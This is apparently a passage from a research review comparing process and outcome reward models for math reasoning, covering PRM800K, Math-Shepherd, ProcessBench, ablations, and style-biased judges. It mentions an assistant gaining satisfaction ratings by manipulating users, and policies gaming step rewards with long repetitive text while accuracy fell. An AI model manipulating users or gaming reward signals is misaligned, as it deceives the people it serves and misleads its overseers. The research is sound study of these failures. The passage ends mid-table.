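The raters' disagreement matters most for the drop in trace error from 12.4% for the policy trained on right answers to 5.5% for the policy trained on the outcome reward model's score. Both raters found an error in 2.1% of the first policy's solutions and 2.6% of the second's, so the first did slightly better by that standard. At least one rater found an error in 22.8% of the first policy's solutions and 8.4% of the second's. The whole improvement therefore comes from solutions on which the raters disagreed, which fell from 20.7% to 5.8%.

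The improvement is still about three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance in which problems the raters saw, unless stricter raters happened to get more of one policy's solutions. But we can't tell whether training on the reward model's score removed real mistakes that half the raters overlooked, or awkward phrasing that half the raters wrongly marked as a mistake.

The evidence that an outcome reward model can recognise better reasoning is stronger than the evidence that training on its scores produces better reasoning. When the outcome reward model chose among solutions from the policy trained on human-written ones, errors that both raters reported fell from 4.8% to 0.6%, and those that at least one reported fell from 18.0% to 8.3%. With no reward model, the difference between training on right answers and training on human-written solutions also has the same direction by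 both measures.

Other researchers have found moderate to excellent agreement on school arithmetic. *GRACE* (2023) used almost the same instructions and reports a kappa of 0.93 between two annotators on 100 solutions. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), teachers marked the first error in simulated students' solutions, with a kappa of 0.75. Both sets apparently mixed right and wrong answers, so neither figure separately measures agreement on right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

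Even experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and gave them reference solutions. The first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the GSM8K solutions that the experts finally judged sound, but they agreed on the location of the first error in only 66.7% of those finally judged flawed. Across all four levels of difficulty, the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions, almost all because no three experts out of five agreed.

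### Why mathematics may be a special case

Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from the outcome reward model's success in arithmetic, where wrong steps rarely lead to the right number, so answer labels and step labels mostly agree. Working out the answer without the written steps may also be unusually hard for a reward model there, compared with checking them. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome; they give the example of an assistant that earns higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

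The first reason weakens within mathematics as problems get harder. In ProcessBench, the share of solutions with right answers that had at least one wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems in MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Labels based only on the final answer would mark all of these flawed solutions as correct.

Training on checked answers, as DeepSeek later did for R1, doesn't seem to reduce that share by itself. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check right answers from three other models and found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of them. When they trained a model with a reward for right answers only, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

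*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that rewarding right answers does encourage correct reasoning on the training problems, though with no guarantee for others. The two findings are compatible, because a model can reason soundly more often even if the share of its right answers that rest on flawed reasoning doesn't fall. For example, if that share stays at 30% while accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the model solves 42% of problems with sound reasoning, up from 28%, and 18% with flawed reasoning, up from 12%.

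The second reason fails if a model can produce the answer without reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model trained only on right answers. Human annotators found that some of its solutions went through invalid steps and then jumped to the correct answer. The researchers then made the model answer without any reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83% for problems where the solution made such a jump, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning.

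Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a significant part of the explanation. A reward model that had seen the same problems during its early training might also recognise correct answers from memory, and so depend much less on checking the steps. The 2022 model probably could not rely on memory in this way, since its base model, given five examples and a single attempt, got 77.7% of the problems wrong.

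Fan and colleagues also applied their method outside mathematics, to AI agents that search the web or use software tools. There it improved the scorers' ability to find the first wrong step by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, and then there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

Step labels also lose some of their advantage across a wider range of subjects. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained process and outcome reward models under the same conditions. The process reward model did better overall in mathematics, where humans had labelled the steps, but only about as well as the outcome reward model across 14 subjects, where a language model had labelled them. When Lee and colleagues added errors to the mathematics labels, the process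 reward model was particularly sensitive to them. Poor step labels may therefore explain the similar results across the 14 subjects as much as good answer labels do.

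## PRM800K: paying people to check every step

Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, all for school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 for *Let's Verify Step by Step* and released them as PRM800K. These labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems whose answers a program can check. The model that wrote the solutions and the main reward models that scored them all started from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings.

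### Three labels for a step

Raters marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Under the instructions, a step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify. A step that also moves the solution forward is positive. All other steps are negative. In the mask problem, "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day" would be positive, repeating that Tyrion goes out three times a day would be neutral, and the claim that there are two days in a day would be negative.

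These definitions favour reasoning that is easy to follow as well as correct. A true statement that hides a difficult calculation counts as negative because a reader can't easily verify it. The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding how to treat doubtful steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. They eventually counted neutral steps as positive.

In the main phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, raters stopped at the first step they labeled negative in each solution. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to keep the comparison with answer labels simple. If a solution's answer is wrong, an answer label shows that there is a mistake, and step labels also show where the first one is. Marking later mistakes too would have given step labels a further advantage and taken more work. Finding only the first mistake takes about as much work as deciding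 whether a solution is correct without looking at its answer.

### Convincing wrong solutions

Labels on obviously bad solutions would have added little, so the researchers had their best reward model so far score many solutions to each problem, and sent raters the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. Each contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed. They retrained the reward model on the new labels and repeated the process, for a total of ten rounds. In a later simulation, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random.

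As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps were correct. PRM800K therefore contains few lucky guesses, the cases that best separate rewarding reasoning from rewarding answers. But it contains many solutions with several sound steps before the first mistake. The reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, so it can't use the final answer to predict the labels on those early steps.

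### What the raters knew

Before joining the main phase, raters labelled solutions to 30 screening questions. The researchers had already marked the steps a rater could reasonably call wrong, and only raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time could continue. In each later round, the researchers mixed in 10 to 20 more check problems at random. They removed raters whose performance fell too far and used the common mistakes to write guidance for the rest.

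These checks would catch a rater who chose at random. They would also catch many who looked only at final answers, because they couldn't tell from a wrong answer which step was at fault. But the 75% threshold applies to questions the researchers selected, so it doesn't measure how accurate the labels are on ordinary solutions.

Raters saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Lightman and colleagues left out reference solutions to avoid favouring one route to the answer, and included the answer because it can help raters notice their own misunderstandings. Seeing the answer can also influence how raters label the steps. A rater who sees that a solution ends in the wrong answer knows some step must be wrong, and may blame the first one that looks odd. If the answer is right, the same rater may let a doubtful step pass.

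About 87% of the solutions in the main phase had wrong answers, so raters probably came to expect a mistake. That should have made them search harder, which helps when mistakes are hard to spot, but it may also have led them to reject some sound steps. The researchers didn't collect labels with the answer hidden, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### Multiplying the steps

Besides multiplying the step probabilities to score a whole solution, the researchers tried using the lowest one. The two methods treat length differently:

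| Solution | Product | Lowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Nine steps at 0.98 and one at 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Twenty steps at 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Nine steps at 0.98 and one at 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the step probabilities gives the chance that the whole solution is correct, if each is the chance that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. The labels suit this well because raters stopped at the first mistake, so almost every step they labelled followed steps they had accepted.

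Multiplying the step scores penalizes longer solutions. If a step that looks fine scores 0.98, twenty such steps score about the same as ten steps where nine look fine and one has a 20% chance of being wrong. Part of this penalty is fair, since a longer solution has more places to go wrong. But if the reward model rarely gives even a trivial step more than 0.98, writing one calculation over two lines lowers the score without changing the reasoning. Using the lowest step score instead of the product made little difference to the results, with 77.6% of problems solved compared with 78.2%.

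### More right answers

The researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of training, then checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one. They also tried recent American school exams (AP) and mathematics contests (AMC), with 100 solutions per question. The exams came out after OpenAI had compiled GPT-4's training data, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

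| Test | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

The process reward model came first on every test, though the newer tests are small. On MATH, its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, but the process reward model did not. This was presumably because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that the outcome reward model scored very highly.

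GPT-4 solved one trigonometry problem only 0.1% of the time, or about twice in 1,860 attempts, but the process reward model still gave a correct solution the highest score. The researchers chose that example for its success, but they also show failures, including one where the reward model accepted a solution that counted five ways to swap two balls of the same colour when there were ten.

The comparison on MATH wasn't a fair test of the labels. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, while the process reward model was trained on convincing wrong ones. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large process reward model to label the solutions, then trained much smaller reward models, all on the same solutions.

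| Labels | How they treat a lucky guess | Show where the mistake is |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks the final answer | As correct | No |
| Large reward model judges the whole solution | As incorrect, if it detects the bad step | No |
| Large reward model judges each step | As incorrect from the bad step, if it detects it | Yes |

Step labels worked best for every amount of data, and whole-solution labels from the large reward model worked better than answer checks. Rejecting lucky guesses therefore seems to have helped, and locating the mistake helped further. A small number of step labels also did about as well as a large number of answer labels, which may explain why the earlier arithmetic comparison found so little difference.

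These results all count right answers, so they show that judging steps is a good way to find right answers, but they don't directly show that the chosen solutions have sounder reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), gives another advantage of process supervision, that it "directly trains the model to produce a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by ...". That may be true of a policy trained on step scores, but this experiment only selected from finished solutions. The announcement also says it is unknown how far the results extend beyond mathematics.

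### Step labels without raters

Few developers could afford to pay people to check every step. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels the steps automatically instead. A language model continues the solution from a given step eight times, and a program checks the final answers. The step's "hard" label is good if any of the answers is right, and its "soft" label is the share that are right.

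This makes the step labels depend on the outcome again. Suppose the solution to the mask problem has just stated that there are two days in a day. If one of the eight continuations ignores that statement, calculates 6 × 2 and answers 12, the statement gets a hard label of 1. *Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and acknowledges that this definition introduces some noise.

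Wrong steps can be labeled good, and sound steps can be labeled bad. If a continuation recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of eight will do so 57% of the time, and the wrong step will count as good. If the problem is so hard that continuations from a sound step succeed only 5% of the time, all eight will fail 66% of the time, and the sound step will count as bad.

The labels were still useful for finding right answers. The new reward model chose from 256 solutions per problem by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and picked right answers for 44.5% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. *Math-Shepherd* also used the step scores to train a small Mistral model, whose accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when it trained on an outcome reward model's scores.

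### Better at finding mistakes, no better at finding answers

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set of labels, then used each trained version to choose among eight solutions to each problem. They also tested each version on ProcessBench, where it had to find the first wrong step.

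| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Sampled continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

Human labels worked best by far for finding mistakes, and with the least data. For choosing right answers, the four were within two percentage points of one another, and all scored below the 66.2% from a majority vote.

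The advantage of human labels was largest on hard problems. On GSM8K, the reward model trained on Qwen's sampled continuations scored higher than the one trained on PRM800K (74.0 against 68.2), but on the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH it scored 19.8 against 44.3. There, it accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on human labels accepted 86%. We would expect this if sound steps in hard problems were often labeled as errors because every continuation failed.

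ProcessBench also contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite at least one wrong step. A reward model that scored only answers would approve all of them. The model trained on PRM800K located the mistake in about a third of them, while the same model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels did so in fewer than 4%. Compared with the best-of-1860 result, this is more direct evidence that human step labels make a reward model sensitive to reasoning, although the model still missed about two thirds of the mistakes.

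The Qwen team then kept only the solutions where a language model judge and the sampled continuations agreed on the location of the first mistake. This discarded about 60% of the data in one experiment but produced much better labels. The team's released reward models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, located the mistake in about 56% and 66% of the 521 solutions, respectively.

Their larger model also shows that best-of-N is a weak test because it can hide large differences between reward models. In that test, the model chose right answers 69.3% of the time, and an outcome reward model of the same size did so 68.9% of the time. On ProcessBench, they scored 78.3 and 38.9 respectively.

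Best-of-N can penalise a strict reward model, because its measured accuracy falls if it rejects a lucky correct answer in favour of a solution with better reasoning but an error at the end. Zhang and colleagues suspect that tuning models to this test pushed them towards judging answers. In four publicly available process reward models, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Since the lowest score largely determines a solution's overall score, those models often worked much like outcome reward models. Experiments that change or remove parts of a solution test more directly whether a model rewards reasoning or answers.

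The source of the labels also affects how to combine the step scores. Sampled continuations estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, and multiplying several estimates of the same chance makes no sense. If that chance stays at 0.7 through ten steps, the product is about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for reward models trained on continuations, while the product or the minimum worked better with human labels or a language model judge.

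### Whether answer labels could be enough

Step labels clearly contain more information, but training may not need them. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, rewards for whole solutions are enough.

An analogy with shopping helps to explain why. If bread and milk cost 5 together, bread and eggs cost 6, and milk and eggs cost 7, the totals reveal that bread costs 2, milk 3 and eggs 4. Similarly, if many solutions share some steps and differ in others, their total rewards contain information about the separate steps. The theorem doesn't require recovering each step's reward exactly. It limits the error in predicting the average total reward of a new policy, which is at most a constant times

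H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(|R| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled solutions, |R| is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, or how much more often the new policy takes any given step in any given situation than the policy that produced the data. Doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as much data for the same guarantee, if nothing else changes. That is a large increase, but much better than a requirement that grows exponentially.

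Coverage is a problem for language models. The theorem helps most when different routes lead to the same situation, as when a robot reaches the same place by two paths. For a language model, the situation normally includes all the text so far, so two solutions that differ at one step never reach the same situation afterward. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten steps, the ratios multiply and C is 2^10 = 1,024 instead of 2. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's advantage disappears when a method treats each token as a separate action.

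The theorem has a more basic limit when applied to reasoning. It assumes that the total reward is the sum of the true rewards for the steps. If the total is 1 for every right answer, a wrong step that doesn't affect the answer doesn't lower the reward. The theorem then shows that answer labels can teach a policy to get right answers, but not that they can teach it to avoid lucky guesses.

The result also depends on having a fixed dataset with good coverage. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a policy that must gather its own data. They give an efficient method for many such problems, but also construct a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes requires exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. All three people who proved the first theorem also worked on this paper, so it is better read as showing the theorem's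 limits than as a rebuttal.

### Training a policy on step scores

Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step by how much it changes the expected outcome leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome. They show that rewarding the expected outcome itself, which *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels estimate from sampled continuations, can lead to a worse policy. Suppose the chance of success is 0.9 both before and after a sentence of filler. The filler should get a reward of 0 because it changes nothing, but its soft label is 0.9.

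*Linking Process to Outcome* reports that policies trained on the scores of two existing types of process reward model learned to write long, repetitive solutions. Their rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The paper proposes estimating h, the chance that a step introduces an error into a solution that was correct until then, and rewarding the step with ln(1 − h). The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the product that Lightman and colleagues used. The reward is never above zero, so a policy gains nothing by adding filler.

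After training with this reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 77.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 71.6% using an ordinary process reward model and 76.2% using a program that checked final answers. The paper also measured how much it helps to know where the first mistake is. In a best-of-128 test, the new reward model chose right answers 38.2% of the time when its training data included no mistake locations, 47.6% with a tenth of the available locations, and 56.6% with all of them. Those locations came from sampled continuations, and the tests again counted right answers, so they did not measure any gain in the soundness of the reasoning.

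### Verifiers that write out their checks

Most process reward models score each step without explaining the score. Newer verifiers, such as the scorer that Fan and colleagues trained on answer labels, write an analysis of the solution before giving a verdict. By 2026, verifiers like these had the best scores on ProcessBench. In the Qwen team's tests, OpenAI's o1-mini had already scored 87.9 with only a prompt.

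Lee and colleagues, who compared process and outcome reward models across 14 subjects, also trained two verifiers that write out their analysis. One checked each step and stopped at the first mistake, and the other analysed the whole solution before judging whether the final answer was correct. In mathematics, both generally beat the reward models that only give numbers. Across the 14 subjects, the verifier that judged the answer was the most reliable, while the one that checked steps did worst. Verifiers that write out their analysis also did better in further tests on medical and legal questions, where the one that checked steps sometimes did as well as the one that judged the answer.

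They give two main reasons for the poor results of step checking. First, longer solutions offer more chances to reject a sound step by mistake, by the same arithmetic that takes twenty good steps down to 0.67. Second, when making the training data, they kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first mistake. This removed many long solutions from the training data, though they were common in the tests.

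A third reason depends on what the verifier is for. Lee and colleagues found that step checkers did especially badly on ProcessBench solutions with a wrong step but a right answer, because the checkers rejected them. These 521 solutions, 15.3% of the benchmark, are the same ones the Qwen team used. The Qwen team counted finding the mistake as a success, whereas Lee and colleagues counted approving the solution as one. Some of these solutions correct their own mistakes, so approving them is reasonable, but others are lucky guesses. Neither study separates the two kinds, so a verdict counted as a failure in one study may be good judgment by the other's standard.

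The outcome verifiers did, however, use the steps before the answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced those steps with steps from other solutions, the verifiers' performance fell sharply. They also report that the answer-judging verifier, which writes out an analysis, took 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as a reward model that only gives a number.

### Outside mathematics

The 14-subject comparison used multiple-choice questions with ten options, so bad reasoning probably led to the right answer far more often than it would in a calculation. A test that counts right answers then gives a strict step checker less credit than it deserves. The step labels came from a language model, which may also have limited the step checkers' performance. *R-PRM* (2025), which describes another verifier that writes out its reasoning, calls the shortage of good step-level data an unsolved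 challenge even for mathematics.

Better tests exist. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists MR-Ben, which tests how well models check reasoning in mathematics, logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code.

Some researchers have moved away from asking whether each step is correct. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a process reward model to judge how well steps follow from one another, on the theory that this skill carries over between subjects better than knowledge of particular facts. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that many kinds of reasoning don't divide neatly into steps, so it scores the reasoning as a whole for confidence, relevance and coherence. After training on these scores, a small Llama model improved by 8.8 percentage points on a mathematics test, 8.7 on questions that require combining several documents,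 and 7.1 on predicting what code does.

Nearly all of the benefit in choosing answers came from coherence. Choosing one of the Llama model's responses by coherence alone gave the right answer 78.55% of the time, against 78.57% with all three scores and 67.17% with a random choice. The coherence score came from an existing reward model that rates the text as a whole. A coherent argument can score well on such a measure even if it rests on an invented fact, a mistake that PRM800K's raters were told to mark as negative.

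## Removing parts of a solution to see what a reward model scores

Reward models that judge mathematics may also depend largely on whether a solution is internally consistent. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing or changing one part of a finished solution at a time and scoring it again. If a reward model scored only final answers, deleting the steps before the answer would leave its score unchanged.

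### Six changes and three measures

The researchers tested four public reward models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Two were process reward models from the Skywork project, based on Qwen. The other two, a process reward model and an outcome reward model, came from the RLHFlow project and were based on Llama 3.1. All four were trained to predict correctness rather than human preferences. For the process reward models, the researchers used the score of the last step as the score of the whole solution.

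The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench, an English version of the Chinese university entrance exam, and Minerva Math, a set of university-level technical questions.

| Change | What the reward model received |
|---|---|
| Question removed | The full solution and nothing else |
| First half removed | The question and the later steps |
| Second half removed | The question and the earlier steps |
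| All steps removed | The question and the final answer |
| Questions shuffled | The full solution with another problem's question |
| Numbers changed | The full solution, with random numbers in the question |

Xu and colleagues first measured how far each score moved, in either direction. This measure can be misleading on its own. Suppose three solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and removing the question lowers each score by 0.3. All three scores have changed, but the same solution still scores highest.

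They therefore also compared the rankings before and after each change, using Spearman's rank correlation. For n solutions without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places a solution moves. If two neighbours in a ranking of four swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. It is 0.8 whether the swap is at the top, where it changes which solution wins, or at the bottom, where it doesn't. The third measure was best-of-N accuracy, which shows whether the changes led the reward model to choose fewer right answers.

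### What happened to scores and choices

The researchers measured score changes with the smaller Skywork model, using 32 solutions to each question. Removing all the steps changed scores the most. Removing the question changed both scores and rankings the least, while removing the first half of the steps changed the rankings much more. Putting random numbers in the question affected scores more than using a completely different question, especially on GSM8K.

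The best-of-N results below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over four of the problem sets. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama models chose among 8 written by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model.

| Input | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama process | Llama outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66.5 | 67.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
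| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Second half removed | 64.6 | 64.5 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Questions shuffled | 65.4 | 64.7 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| No reward model | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

With the complete input, the smaller Skywork model improved accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. The gain fell to 1.7 points without the question, 1.1 without the first half of the steps and 0.2 without the second half. Differences this small are unreliable. Removing the question slightly raised accuracy on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench and lowered it on the other two sets.

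The Llama results are more informative because the reward models had more room to help. Removing the question reduced the outcome reward model's 10.4-point gain by 3.0 points, the same as removing the first half of the steps. Xu and colleagues call this a minor loss, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the question matters less than the reasoning. With shuffled questions, both Llama models chose worse solutions than they would have by picking at random, so they were clearly using the question.

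### Consistency and soundness

The results are good evidence that these reward models don't score only the final answer. The most convincing figure is the Llama outcome model's 32.6% with the second half of each solution removed. That half would normally include the final answer, so the model's scores must have reflected signs of a good solution in the early steps.

Removing the question did less harm than including one that clashed with the solution. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether the parts of their input fit together, rather than whether the reasoning solves the problem. If they are right, the models go beyond checking the answer and reward reasoning that is present and consistent, but they don't check whether it is sound.

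The experiments don't fully establish the second half of that conclusion, because the researchers never put a wrong step into a solution. A careful checker might have produced much the same results. If the question is changed so that Tyrion goes out seven times a day, a solution that multiplies by three deserves a lower score. A checker can also often work without the question, because most solutions repeat the facts they use. Without the question, it would go wrong only on a solution that is consistent but misreads the problem, like the lucky guess with four outings and three masks on each.

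Truncated solutions are also unusual input for a reward model trained on complete ones, which may give a bare answer a strange score simply because its training data contained few bare answers. The large score changes after removing all the steps are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and Xu and colleagues give no best-of-N results for bare answers that might strengthen that evidence.

Removing the second half takes away both the later steps and the answer, so any effect on the score could come from losing either. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested language models that continue a damaged piece of reasoning. Deleting only the sentence stating the answer from GSM8K solutions made a 3-billion-parameter model nearly 20 times less sensitive to damage near the end. Earlier experiments of this kind had apparently been detecting the position of the answer rather than the important steps.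 Reward models may behave differently, but the same deletion would show whether the Skywork models needed the later steps or just the answer.

### Length and formatting in preference reward models

People's choices between responses partly reflect style, which gives reward models trained on those choices another reason to depend on more than the answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from a French website where people compare chatbots. Of the formatting features it examined, bold text was most strongly associated with winning. Adjusting for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 chatbots, although the overall ranking stayed much the same.

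*RM-Bench* (2024) measures how much style affects reward models. It pairs correct responses with subtly incorrect ones and presents each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Even the best of nearly 40 reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy when the style favoured the wrong response, which is worse than guessing.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the same test to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model they had trained on a public preference dataset. They then estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on each part of the test, reweighted the pairs and retrained the model.

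| Training | Correct response has the richer style | Same style | Wrong response has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

Log-odds give a rough comparison of the weights. After ordinary training, correctness had an effect of about 0.9 when the styles matched, and a richer style added or subtracted about 1.1. Reweighting reduced the effect of style to about 0.4 but left the effect of correctness almost unchanged. These pairs can differ in their conclusions as well as their reasoning, so the test doesn't show how much weight the model gives to sound steps.

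Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed a mild bias toward longer responses, choosing them 56–63% of the time across public datasets, but reward models trained on those choices developed a much stronger link between length and score.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* isolates such features more carefully. It used a language model to rewrite each response to exaggerate one feature, then to rewrite the result to remove that feature. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, which matters because rewriting might itself affect the score. The four reward models and three language-model judges tested preferred responses with lists 89.5% of the time and padded responses 60.1% of the time.

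A strong preference isn't necessarily a mistake, though. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, because people liked lists too, but on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Someone who wanted a reward model to match its raters would therefore leave the preference for lists alone, but rewarding sound reasoning would require correcting for the raters' own taste.

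Length doesn't always dominate the score. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and length had a correlation of only 0.31 with the score. The model picked the longest response 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs of overcorrection in several recent reward models trained to remove length bias. The effect of length evidently depends on the reward model, so figures from 2024 may not apply to newer ones.

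### AI judges who see an explanation

Developers also use language models as judges by prompting them instead of training them on ratings. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 such models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They kept the answer the same and varied the explanation that came with it. GPT-5.4 mini wrote both the answers and the explanations.

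| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges accepted more answers of both kinds. To find out whether they had become better at telling right from wrong or merely more lenient, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates the two:

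d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½[z(W) + z(R)]

W and R are the rejection rates for wrong and right answers, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination between right and wrong answers, and a lower c means a stronger tendency to accept answers. With the average rates in the table, step-by-step reasoning lowers c from −0.46 to −0.88 but raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.63. The researchers calculated both values separately for each judge and found a clear shift towards acceptance but no clear change in discrimination.

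Two controls help to explain the shift. Adding an explanation with no details about the image or question made judges very slightly stricter, so the shift did not come merely from having text after the answer. When the researchers attached reasoning written for a different question, all 14 judges became stricter, and the rejection rate for right answers rose by 30.7 percentage points. The judges were responding to whether the explanation supported the answer, much as the Llama reward models responded to whether a solution fitted its question.

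Across 41 persuasion techniques, the strength of the rhetoric did not correlate with how many extra wrong answers the judges accepted. Current models commonly accept more wrong answers when they see explanations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more on average. Luna was still misled on a second dataset.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports larger differences between judges in a text-only experiment. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The judges saw its answers with and without its reasoning. When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, it accepted about 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers when it saw the reasoning, down from about 29% to 8%.

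Tu and colleagues see this as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence. But Claude also rejected 44% of right answers, up from about 9%. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, partly because most of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. When the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

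The researchers then inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. With these at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. Making all four statements false lowered Qwen3-8B's rate further, to 47.6%, but raised GPT-4o's slightly, to 23.4%. Adding irrelevant statements therefore had a much more consistent effect than making them false. A judge that checked only whether the steps supported the answer would have ignored these statements, whether they were true or false.

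In both experiments the judges' task was to assess the answer, so following the reasoning mattered only as a way to do that. Neither experiment compared sound and flawed reasoning for the same right answer. People in the earlier experiments were similarly sensitive to flaws but willing to trust a plausible explanation. Treating prompted models as stand-ins for reward models trained on human ratings would still be risky.

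### A cleaner test

Pairs of sound and flawed solutions matched on answer, length and tone, as described earlier, would test more directly whether a reward model rewards sound reasoning. Some of the flawed solutions should contradict themselves, and others should be consistent but wrong about the problem. Without both kinds, the test can't distinguish a reward model that checks soundness from one that checks only whether the steps are consistent with each other.

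The mask problem, with three outings a day and two masks on each, shows how this could work. The last three columns give the score each type of reward model would assign, relative to the original.

| Version | Solution | Scores answers | Scores consistency | Scores soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
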